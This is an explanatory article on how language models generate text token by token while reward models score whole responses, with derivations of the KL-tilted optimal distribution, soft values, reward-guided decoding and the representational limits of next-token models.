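# Token-by-Token Generation and Whole-Response Scoring in Language Models

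## How text is generated and how it is scored

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each new token depends on the ones before it. A reward model is a second network, usually built from a copy of a language model, that takes a complete response and returns a single number for its quality. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use that number to train language models towards answers that people prefer. They also use it when a model is answering, either to choose among several finished responses or to steer a response that is still incomplete.

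The network that generates text and the network that scores it are closely related, but the first works token by token and the second works on the whole text. This difference comes partly from the mathematics of sampling, and partly from how people give judgements and which outputs developers train.

### The next-token loop

Call the prompt $x$ and the response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, where the last token $y_T$ is a special end-of-sequence token. An unfinished response, meaning the first $t$ tokens, is a prefix. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole response into one factor per token:

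$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. The rule is an identity, so any distribution over responses can be factorised this way.

A language model learns the factors on the right. At each step the network reads the prompt and the prefix and outputs one number, a logit, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $q(v)$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

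$$\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp q(v)}{\sum_{v'} \exp q(v')}$$

If a toy vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The generation program draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again on the longer text. The loop repeats until the program draws the end-of-sequence token (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025, *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*). The model therefore has to learn from examples when to predict this token, as it does with any other. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes how this learning can fail. Much training code reuses the end-of-sequence token as padding, the filler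 that evens out text lengths in a batch, and then leaves all padding out of the training loss. A model trained that way is never trained to predict the end-of-sequence token, and often continues past the point where its summary should have stopped.

The network is a transformer, whose attention layers let each position use information from other positions. Language models add a causal mask, which blocks attention to later positions, so the output at position $t$ depends only on the tokens up to $t$. Without the mask, the network could copy the next token from the training text instead of predicting it.

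### Why the probabilities are local

Sampling needs probabilities that add up to one. Over a vocabulary, this takes only some tens of thousands of exponentials and a division. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) notes that normalising each step in this way also normalises the distribution over whole sequences. This is because, when the product of the per-token probabilities is summed over every choice of the last token, the last factor adds up to one and drops out. The same then happens to each earlier factor in turn. Blondel and colleagues add the technical condition that the model must emit the end-of-sequence token with certainty once the text reaches a maximum length.

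The alternative is to start from a score for the complete response. A function $R(x, y)$ that gives each response a number also defines a distribution, with probability $\exp R(x,y) / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\exp R(x, y')$ over every possible response $y'$. Such a distribution is called an energy-based model, and $Z$ is its partition function. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes the partition function as often unknown and intractable to compute. For text, according to Blondel and colleagues, the exact sum has on the order of $V^T$ terms, where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $T$ is the maximum response length. With 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, that is about $10^{470}$ terms.

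Markov-chain Monte Carlo methods can sample without knowing $Z$. They start from some text and revise it repeatedly, and in the long run the revised texts follow the right distribution. But these samplers are hard to parallelise, and Blondel and colleagues point out that nobody runs them to convergence in practice, so they do not produce truly independent samples. Dai and Du similarly describe the general trade-off, noting that an energy over the whole object can be simpler to write down than a chain of factors, but inference with it takes much more computation.

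In principle, a generator built from next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over texts, and it allows exact sampling. But it offers no direct way to control properties of the whole text. A whole-response score implies a particular next-token rule, but computing that rule requires averaging over every possible continuation of each prefix.

### The reward model

A scorer needs no such sum because it only has to produce one number for a text that already exists. The standard method, as described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is to take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer, which maps the network's internal vector (the hidden state) to vocabulary logits, with a linear layer that maps the same vector to a single reward. *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a software library for studying the internals of reward models, describes the same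 change as reducing the output matrix from one row per vocabulary token to a single row. In the pipeline of Huang and colleagues, the new row starts from random weights, while the rest of the network starts from a language model already fine-tuned on the task.

The single row takes the hidden state at the last token as input. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) explains that under a causal mask, only the last position gathers information from the entire response. The scorer inherits this mask but does not need it. Blondel and colleagues remark that since a scorer only processes complete texts, it could just as well let every position attend to every other, then use the first vector or the average of them all. Encoder models work this way, with a special classification token to collect the result.

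Training uses pairs of finished responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that an annotator preferred. The usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it as follows. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength. Write each strength as $e^{r}$, so that $r$ can be any real number, and the chance that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected response $y_r$ becomes

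$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, the predicted probability is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, and the loss is 0.31. If the two scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Each training step raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The gradient is larger when the model ranks the pair incorrectly, in proportion to 0.73 rather than 0.27.

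The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged, as Lambert notes. Because the two responses in a pair always answer the same prompt, the training data also do not set a common zero point across prompts. A score of 2 for a poem and 1 for some tax advice is therefore not evidence that the poem is better. This is not a problem when the task is to compare responses to the same prompt.

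Comparing pairs of responses also avoids computing the partition function. If the probability of a response were $\exp r(x,y)/Z(x)$, then $Z(x)$ would cancel in the ratio of probabilities for any two responses to $x$. Blondel and colleagues present pairwise preferences as a popular way to fit $R$ when the partition function is intractable.

Comparisons are also easy to produce in large numbers. Lambert reports that for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, each prompt came with four to nine responses to rank, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Huang and colleagues trained on 92,858 pairs of Reddit post summaries, with a median length of only about 30 tokens.

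### Why annotators compare finished texts

The restriction to complete responses comes from the annotators, not from the Bradley-Terry formula. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) observes that people find partial sequences hard to compare, and that most preference datasets contain no such comparisons. Single tokens are even harder to compare. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that one token often has no clear meaning by itself, and that even human annotators struggle to label preferences at that level.

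Even for patient annotators, scoring a prefix would be difficult because its quality depends on what follows it. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, takes the natural score for a prefix to be the expected reward of the finished response, given the tokens so far. That expectation is over future tokens, so it depends on the model that will generate them. The same opening of a proof might be a good start for a strong model but leave a weak one unable to finish. An annotator grading the opening would have to guess which model will complete it, a problem that doesn't arise with a finished response.

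### One network, two tasks

A language model generates text one token at a time, but like a reward model, it can process a given text in one parallel pass, which lets it compute the text's probability. All the tokens are known in advance, so the network processes every position at once, and the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting the output at earlier positions. The text's probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token. For example, a response of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 has probability 0.342. Training also processes all positions in parallel, which is why Blondel and colleagues list highly parallel training among the main advantages of these models.

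Generation is sequential because the input at position $t+1$ does not exist until the program has drawn the token before it. This constraint comes from the task rather than the transformer, but it still affects speed.

Several methods use a language model's probabilities as scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues explain that one can then recover a reward for any response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ is a constant. This gives a score for the whole response even though the network has no scalar output. Qiu and colleagues describe GenRM, which appends a question about whether the answer is right and uses the probability of the token "yes"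 as the reward.

### What a reward model outputs before the end

A reward model with a causal mask can output a value before the response is complete, because it has a hidden state at every position and the single row of weights applies to any of them. *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark for models that use tools, describes its reward model as having a head that outputs a value for each token, with the loss applied only to the value at a special token placed at the end. Because of the mask, the value at position $t$ is the same as the value the model would output if it received only the first $t$ tokens.

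The Bradley-Terry loss contains only the score at the last token, so training doesn't constrain the earlier scores. Rashid and colleagues prove that these can take arbitrary values without changing the loss. Shared weights might still give them some meaning by accident, but the available readings show little sign of this. Huang and colleagues show one response with its reward at each token: −4.87 at the first, −7.04 at the fifth, −1.83 two tokens before the end, and 0.65 at the end-of-sequence token, the only value their pipeline uses. In every response they looked at, the values before the end were almost always negative. Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment* reports an off-the-shelf reward model's scores for a friendly sentence about walking the dog, extended one word at a time. The score fell from 2.17 after "I love to" to −0.39 after "I love to walk", then rose to 2.31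 two words later.

Those are single examples, but Nikulkov measured the effect on a held-out tenth of a preference dataset, using standard reward models built on seven language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The reward models picked the preferred response in 84 to 94% of pairs at the last token, but in only 48 to 60% halfway through the responses, where chance is 50%. The drop came mainly from the training loss and only partly from the missing half of the response. Halfway through, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 60.1% with the standard loss and 88.9% once Nikulkov added terms for the intermediate positions.

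### Where the reward enters training

RLHF trains a language model that picks one token at a time, using a reward model that gives one score per response. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes two equivalent ways to model this process. At the completion level, the whole response is one action with one reward. At the token level, each prefix is a state, each next token is an action, and the reward model's score arrives with the end-of-sequence token.

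The other ingredient is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, which is the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution $p$ has moved from another distribution $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. For example, the KL divergence of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time from a fair coin is 0.37 nats.

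*On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) writes out the reward that each token then receives, with $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training:

$$r_t = r(x, y)\cdot \mathbb{1}[y_t = \text{end}] \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 at the end-of-sequence token and 0 elsewhere. By the chain rule, the logarithms sum over the response to $\log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, so the penalty splits into one term per token. The entire score is assigned to the last token. In a response of 200 tokens, 199 therefore receive only the KL term. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes this arrangement for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm for RLHF. Qiu and colleagues call this a mismatch in granularity, because the algorithm must determine which earlier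 tokens deserve credit for a single late reward.

PPO handles this with another network, the value model, which estimates the expected reward of an unfinished response if the model being trained completes it. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) notes that the value model typically has the same architecture as the reward model, with the scalar output used at any response token, and initializes its own value model from the reward model's weights. The value model is a prefix scorer, meaning a model trained to give an unfinished response a number that predicts how good its completions will be. A reward model can have the same architecture without being trained to do this.

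A response's reward depends heavily on its final token, as responses that hit the length limit show. These responses have no end-of-sequence token, and Interconnects reports that their rewards vary wildly. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* assigns them a fixed penalty, such as −10, instead of the reward model's score.

### Scores at the time of answering

Developers can also apply a score while the language model answers, without changing its weights. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) surveys both main approaches.

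Best-of-n sampling draws n finished responses from the base model, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. The reward model scores only complete texts, as it did in training. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, but this doesn't matter here because best-of-n uses only their ranking.

Reward-guided decoding changes how the model chooses each token. For each candidate token $v$, it adds a scaled reward for the extended prefix to the base model's log-probability, giving $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + r(x, y_{<t}, v)/\beta$, and then picks the token with the highest total or samples from a softmax over the totals. Rashid and colleagues point out that the normalising sum runs over single tokens, which makes it tractable. However, the method requires scores for unfinished text at every step.

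Process reward models score a response at the end of each reasoning step. In the usual setup, according to Lambert, annotators or an automatic procedure label each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the loss applies only at the step boundaries. Each label indicates whether the step itself is sound, but not necessarily whether the response is heading toward a right answer.

Lambert's comparison of these models comes down largely to where the training loss falls:

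| Model | What it predicts | Where the loss applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Quality of the finished response | Last token |
| Outcome reward model | Probability that the final answer is correct | Every response token, all with the same label |
| Process reward model | Whether a reasoning step is correct | End of each step |
| Value model | Expected reward from this prefix onwards | Every response token |

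Papers use these names differently. Wu, for instance, uses "outcome reward model" for anything that evaluates an output as a single unit, which would include the ordinary reward model in the first row.

Some scorers, called generative reward models or judges, are language models that write a critique before giving a verdict, instead of producing a number in a single pass. Lambert reprints a prompt from MT-Bench, an evaluation of chat models, that instructs the judge to compare two answers, briefly explain the comparison, and end with a letter for the winner or a tie. The judge generates both the critique and the letter token by token, and the letter depends on the critique, so two runs on the same pair of answers can give different verdicts. Lambert notes that a common remedy is to set the sampling temperature to 0, so that the program always takes the most probable token instead of drawing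 one at random.

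## Proofs: what next-token rule a whole-response score implies

Reward-guided decoding needs a score for every unfinished response. Reward models are not usually trained to provide one, but it can be derived mathematically. Once a developer sets the tradeoff between reward and drift from the base model, one distribution over complete responses is best, and by the chain rule that distribution has exactly one next-token rule.

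The trade-off is the same as in RLHF. For a prompt $x$, the task is to find the distribution $p$ over responses that maximises

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The constant $\beta$ is the price of drift, since each nat of KL divergence costs $\beta$ units of reward.

### The tilted distribution

Both terms of $J$ are averages over $p$, so they combine into one:

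$$J(p) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator summed to one over all responses. Its actual sum is $Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Dividing by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

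and the objective becomes

$$J(p) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Only the last term depends on $p$, and it is zero when $p = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum, and the objective value of any other distribution is lower by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$. This optimum is the tilted distribution, which is the base model's distribution with each response reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$.

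A smaller $\beta$ tilts the distribution more strongly toward high-reward responses. If two responses differ in reward by 1, tilting multiplies the odds of the better one by 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change $\pi^*$, because the constant cancels between the numerator and $Z(x)$. The lack of a fixed zero point in Bradley-Terry scores is therefore also harmless here. Solving the formula for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for the prompt. The DPO reward comes from this expression.

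Blondel and colleagues point out that $\pi^*$ is an energy-based model with score $r/\beta + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$. They describe RLHF as distilling this model into a language model, because maximising $J$ over language models is the same as minimising the KL divergence to $\pi^*$.

### The next-token rule

Write $s$ for the prompt together with the tokens so far. The probability that $\pi^*$ gives to a next token $v$ is the total weight of all responses that begin with $s, v$, divided by the total weight of all responses that begin with $s$. The base probability of the tokens already in $s$ appears in both totals and cancels. What remains depends on one quantity, the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the base model's completions $z$ of a prefix:

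$$M(s) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\exp(r(s,z)/\beta)\big], \qquad \pi^*(v \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)\,\frac{M(s,v)}{M(s)}$$

The exact rule multiplies each token's base probability by this average for the extended prefix and then renormalises.

In logarithms, with the soft value $V(s) = \beta \log M(s)$, the rule is

$$\log \pi^*(v \mid s) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s) + \frac{V(s,v) - V(s)}{\beta}$$

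Reward-guided decoding has the same form, with a reward model's score for the extended prefix in place of $V(s,v)$. It samples from the tilted distribution only if those scores equal the soft values, up to a constant shared by all candidate tokens.

Soft values also obey a recursion. Averaging over completions of $s$ is the same as averaging over the next token and then over completions of the longer prefix, so

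$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)\exp\big(V(s,v)/\beta\big)$$

and for a finished response the soft value is the reward itself. This is the soft Bellman equation of reinforcement learning. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it, and the soft version has a log of summed exponentials where the ordinary one has a maximum. In general, solving such an equation takes repeated approximation, because a process can return to a state it has already visited. Text generation never does, since every token makes the prefix longer. As Blondel and colleagues observe, one pass from the ends of the responses back to the prompt therefore gives the exact solution.

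That pass has to cover every possible future, so it is as intractable as the partition function. A simpler reward does not necessarily help. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of computing the probability that a text of fixed length ends in the word "love". The property involves only the last token, but the exact calculation still sums over every text that could precede it. If all tokens were independent, one lookup would be enough, but such a model would write very poor text. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) also distinguishes, for a general class of models, between computing each next-token probability, which can be quick, and conditioning exactly on a property of the complete text, which remains hard.

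### An example with two tokens

This example uses a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b, and responses of exactly two tokens, so everything can be computed by hand. The base model generates a first with probability 0.6 and b first with probability 0.4. After a, it generates each token with probability 0.5. After b, it generates a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1. The reward r makes $\exp(r/\beta)$ equal to 16 for the response bb and 1 for the other three responses.

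| Response | Base probability | $\exp(r/\beta)$ | Product | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.1875 |
| ab | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.1875 |
| ba | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.225 |
| bb | 0.04 | 16 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The products sum to 1.6, which is $Z$, and dividing by it gives the last column.

The next-token rule produces the same distribution one token at a time. After a, both completions have weight 1, so the average weight is $M(a) = 1$. After b, the average is $M(b) = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 16 = 2.5$. At the start, it is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2.5 = 1.6$, which equals $Z$. The first token is therefore b with probability $0.4 \times 2.5 / 1.6 = 0.625$. If it is b, the second token is b with probability $0.1 \times 16 / 2.5 = 0.64$. The response bb therefore has probability $0.625 \times 0.64 = 0.40$, as in the table.

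The model chooses the first token before any reward is visible. The token b is good only because it might lead to bb, and after writing b, the base model completes bb only one time in ten.

Now suppose the scorer returns zero for every unfinished response and the true reward at the last token. The first token is then b with its base probability, 0.4. The second token is sampled correctly, with b following b 64% of the time, but the response bb now has probability $0.4 \times 0.64 = 0.256$ instead of 0.40. The procedure therefore samples from the wrong distribution even though the scorer is correct for every finished response.

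Using the expected reward gives a closer result, but still not the correct one. Since $\ln 16 = 2.77$, the reward of bb is $2.77\beta$. The expected reward is a tenth of that after b, $0.277\beta$, and zero after a. The weights for the first token are then $0.6$ for a and $0.4 \times e^{0.277} = 0.528$ for b, so b has probability 0.468. The response bb has probability 0.30.

| Score at the first step | First token b | Response bb | Mean reward$/\beta$ | KL from base model (nats) | $J/\beta$ |
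|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward at either step | 0.400 | 0.040 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Zero | 0.400 | 0.256 | 0.710 | 0.343 | 0.367 |
| Expected reward | 0.468 | 0.300 | 0.830 | 0.411 | 0.419 |
| Soft value | 0.625 | 0.400 | 1.109 | 0.639 | 0.470 |

The last column is the objective, whose maximum is $\log Z = \ln 1.6 = 0.470$. Both faulty rules drift less from the base model than the exact rule does, but their loss in reward outweighs the reduction in drift.

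The same numbers show how the exact rule distributes the reward over tokens. The log-ratio between the tilted and base probabilities is $\ln(0.625/0.4) = 0.446$ for the first b and $\ln(0.64/0.1) = 1.856$ for the second. Each equals the change in soft value from that token, divided by $\beta$. They sum to 2.303, the reward of bb minus the soft value of the empty response. In this sense, the soft value solves the credit problem created by a single late reward, because its change at each token measures that token's contribution to the final score.

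### Soft value and expected reward

The expected reward of a prefix rests on the assumption that the unmodified base model will write the rest. In the example, this means a 10% chance of a second b. But the rule that steers the first token will steer the second one too, and raises that chance to 64%. The soft value includes the benefit of this later steering and also its cost. Applying the result for $J$ to the completions of a prefix shows that

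$$V(s) = \max_{p}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\big[r(s,z)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big\}$$

After b, the steered second token has a mean reward of $0.64 \times 2.77\beta = 1.774\beta$ and a KL penalty of $0.858\beta$. The difference is $0.916\beta = \beta \ln 2.5$, which is the soft value.

This maximum includes the option of sampling completions from the base model, which has zero KL divergence, so the soft value is never below the expected reward. The two are equal only if every completion has the same reward. For large $\beta$, the gap is roughly the variance of the reward divided by $2\beta$. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the soft value approaches the reward of the best completion the base model could produce, however improbable.

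Scoring by expected reward therefore undervalues prefixes with uncertain outcomes. Suppose one opening always leads to a reward of 1, while another leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have an expected reward of 1. At $\beta = 1$, the second has a soft value of 1.43, and the exact rule multiplies its odds relative to the first by 1.54.

The expected reward is the right score if a developer steers only the next token and then lets the base model finish the response. In that case, the optimal rule adds exactly the expected reward divided by $\beta$. Controlled decoding, a form of reward-guided decoding with a trained prefix scorer, uses the expected reward at every step, so it samples from a different distribution than $\pi^*$ even with a perfect scorer. To sample from $\pi^*$, a developer has to train the scorer on the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$, or on the recursion, instead of on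 the expected reward.

### Converting between the two kinds of model

The derivation so far began with a base model and a reward. Blondel and colleagues prove more generally that every energy-based model over complete responses corresponds to exactly one set of next-token logits, and vice versa. They fix the weight of the KL term at 1, which amounts to measuring reward in units of $\beta$.

Let $\rho(s,v)$ be an immediate score for adding token $v$ to prefix $s$, so that the score of a whole response is the sum of its immediate scores. A score that exists only for finished responses fits this form, with everything on the last token. The corresponding logits are

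$$q(s,v) = \rho(s,v) + V_q(s,v), \qquad V_q(s) = \log \sum_{v} \exp q(s,v)$$

with no $V_q$ term once $v$ ends the response. For the tilted distribution, $\rho$ is the base model's log-probability, plus $r/\beta$ at the end-of-sequence token, and $V_q$ is the soft value divided by $\beta$. A logit in such a model therefore combines how well a token fits the text so far with how good the available futures are. Nothing in the output separates the two parts.

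Subtracting $V_q(s,v)$ from $q(s,v)$ recovers the immediate scores. For a given response, this takes operations proportional to $V \times T$, the vocabulary size times the length, and all positions can be computed in parallel. Converting scores to logits requires working backward through all possible continuations, which takes on the order of $V^T$ operations.

A next-token model can also be learned directly from examples, without the explicit conversion. Blondel and colleagues show that when whole-response and next-token models are fitted by maximum likelihood, their lowest achievable losses are equal, and the mapping converts the best scores into the best logits. Teacher forcing, the usual way to train language models, trains the network to predict each token from the true earlier tokens. According to the theorem, its ideal solution fully accounts for the future, even though each training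 target is a single token.

Experiments tested this on synthetic data with a vocabulary and length small enough to compute the partition function exactly. A transformer without a causal mask learned the whole-response score, and a causal transformer learned the logits. Both converged to the same minimum, and their loss curves stayed close throughout training. The result held across several model sizes and ratios of length to vocabulary. The mapping also brought the learned scores into agreement with the learned logits. These are useful checks on the algebra, but both networks learned from samples of the target distribution, which a developer with only a reward model does not yet have.

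The theorem treats $q$ as a table with a separate entry for every prefix and token. A real network only approximates the table, and for that case Blondel and colleagues prove a bound. If $q^*$ is the exact table, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_q \,\|\, \pi^*) \;\le\; 2T \max_{s,v}\,\lvert q^*(s,v) - q(s,v)\rvert$$

The same bound holds with the two distributions swapped. For responses of 100 tokens, a largest logit error of 0.01 limits the divergence to 2 nats. The bound can be very loose because it assumes the largest error occurs at every step. In the two-token example, scoring by expected reward gives a largest logit error of 0.639, so the bound is 2.56 nats, but the actual divergence from $\pi^*$ is 0.05 nats. Sharper results exist for how errors in the soft values accumulate over a long response.

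Blondel and colleagues add that a causal transformer can approximate $q^*$ to any accuracy, provided that its embedding dimension grows with the vocabulary. This result shows only that such a transformer exists. They state that their equivalence holds in function space, where the model can be any function, and leaves out approximation and optimisation error. Unlike a scorer of finished text, the network that computes $q$ must compute both the immediate score and the value of every possible future from the past alone. They leave open whether $q$ is harder to learn than a whole-response score, and by how much.

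### Is next-token training short-sighted?

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, give reason to think it can be much harder. They don't dispute what the chain rule guarantees, but they argue that teacher forcing sometimes prevents a model from learning accurate next-token probabilities. They distinguish this from the familiar complaint that a small error rate per token adds up during generation, which assumes the model has learned those probabilities accurately.

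The test case is a path-star graph, in which $d$ separate paths lead outward from a start node. The prompt lists the edges in random order and names the start and a goal, which is the far end of one path. The model must write the nodes in order from start to goal. Working backward from the goal is easy because every node has only one predecessor. Working forward, the model must first choose among $d$ neighbours, and the correct choice depends on where each path ends.

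Suppose a base model picks a neighbour at random and then follows the edges. The exact rule gives a weight of 1 to the neighbour whose path ends at the goal and 0 to the others. Each neighbour has only one completion, so computing these weights doesn't require summing over exponentially many completions, and an ordinary program would find the answer immediately.

Teacher forcing makes the later nodes too easy. When the network predicts the third node, its input already contains the correct second node, so it only has to find the matching edge in the prompt and copy the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Once the network has learned the cheat, the loss on those nodes no longer helps it learn about the whole path. Only the first node still requires a search, and a partly correct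 procedure does not lower the loss there. Under assumptions Bachmann and Nagarajan list, learning a procedure of $l$ steps from the first node's loss alone takes time exponential in $l$.

They trained a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, on 200,000 graphs until training accuracy was perfect. On new graphs of the same shape, accuracy was about $1/d$, no better than picking a path at random. To check the explanation, they replaced the correct first node with a randomly chosen neighbour. The models then followed that neighbour's path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal, except on graphs with many paths, where training was difficult.

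Two changes to the training helped. When the models learned to write the path in reverse, from goal to start, even those trained from scratch solved the task. The researchers also tried replacing the true earlier nodes in the input with dummy tokens, so that the network had to predict the whole path from the prompt. Most models trained this way could not fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs they learned the task and generalised, including on the first node. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports a more reliable fix for the same task, which is to train the network to predict masked tokens from the text on either side instead of only predicting the next token.

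Blondel and colleagues respond that the minimum of the teacher-forcing objective is an energy-based model, which does take the future into account. They conclude that the problem is the difficulty of reaching the minimum, not the objective itself. In support, they cite Frydenlund's *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) for the view that such failures come from overfitting to spurious correlations under weak supervision, not from a structural incapacity.

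The theorem and the experiment are compatible because the theorem concerns the minimum of the expected loss, which a model that guesses the first node has not reached. Such a model has fitted its training set, but its average loss at that position on new graphs is $\log d$, and the minimum is zero. This is a weak defence of the objective, because the same architectures succeeded after a change in the order of the targets or in what the input revealed, so the objective does affect which solutions training can find. The experiment is the better guide to whether a trained language model will have learned to account for the future, at least for tasks in which the earlier tokens reveal most of the later ones.

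The result is weaker evidence about models that write out intermediate steps before an answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that their finding doesn't contradict earlier proofs that such steps can make hard tasks learnable. In the path-star task, the useful intermediate steps are the reversed path, which never appeared before the first node in the training data.

### What a compact model cannot represent

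Even a perfect training procedure would not settle how large the model must be. The transformer that approximates $q^*$ exists for any fixed maximum length, but Blondel and colleagues set no limit on how fast its size must grow as responses get longer. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) study what a next-token model can represent if its parameters and computation grow only polynomially with length. They allow the parameters to come from any source, even an oracle, so more training data or compute cannot change what such a model can represent.

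Their construction uses Boolean satisfiability. A formula such as "($A_1$ or not $A_2$ or $A_3$) and ($A_1$ or not $A_4$)" is satisfiable if some assignment of true or false to its variables makes it true. Checking a given assignment is quick, but no known method quickly decides for every formula whether a satisfying assignment exists. Lin and colleagues define a distribution over strings that consist of a formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it. Every other string has weight zero. Scoring a finished string is quick because it only requires checking the assignment.

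A next-token model of this distribution would have to solve a much harder problem, deciding whether a formula is satisfiable. Any formula $\varphi$ can be extended to the longer formula "not $A_1$, or $\varphi$", with $\varphi$ rewritten to use fresh variables. Setting $A_1$ to false always satisfies the longer formula, while setting it to true does so only if the other variables satisfy $\varphi$. So, given the longer formula, the correct model assigns "true" a positive probability as the next token exactly when $\varphi$ is satisfiable. One evaluation of the model would therefore decide satisfiability, which complexity theorists believe no compact, fast procedure can do in general. The formal assumption is that NP is not contained in P/poly, the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with the help of stored advice of polynomial length.

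Under this assumption, no compact next-token model matches the distribution exactly, and none even gives positive probability to exactly the strings that have positive probability under the distribution. Lin and colleagues prove that for some distributions, no compact procedure, even a randomized one, estimates the next-token probabilities to within any constant factor, even if every string has positive probability.

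They compare four families of model by what each gives up:

| Model family | Compact parameters | Fast scoring of a given text | Fast sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy-based models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Next-token models with hidden intermediate text | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lookup tables | No | Yes | Yes |

Next-token models have all three conveniences, but this limits the range of distributions they can represent. Hidden intermediate text adds a great deal of expressive power, but only if it comes before the visible answer, where it can influence the tokens that follow. The drawback is that the probability of a visible answer becomes a sum over every hidden text that could have led to it.

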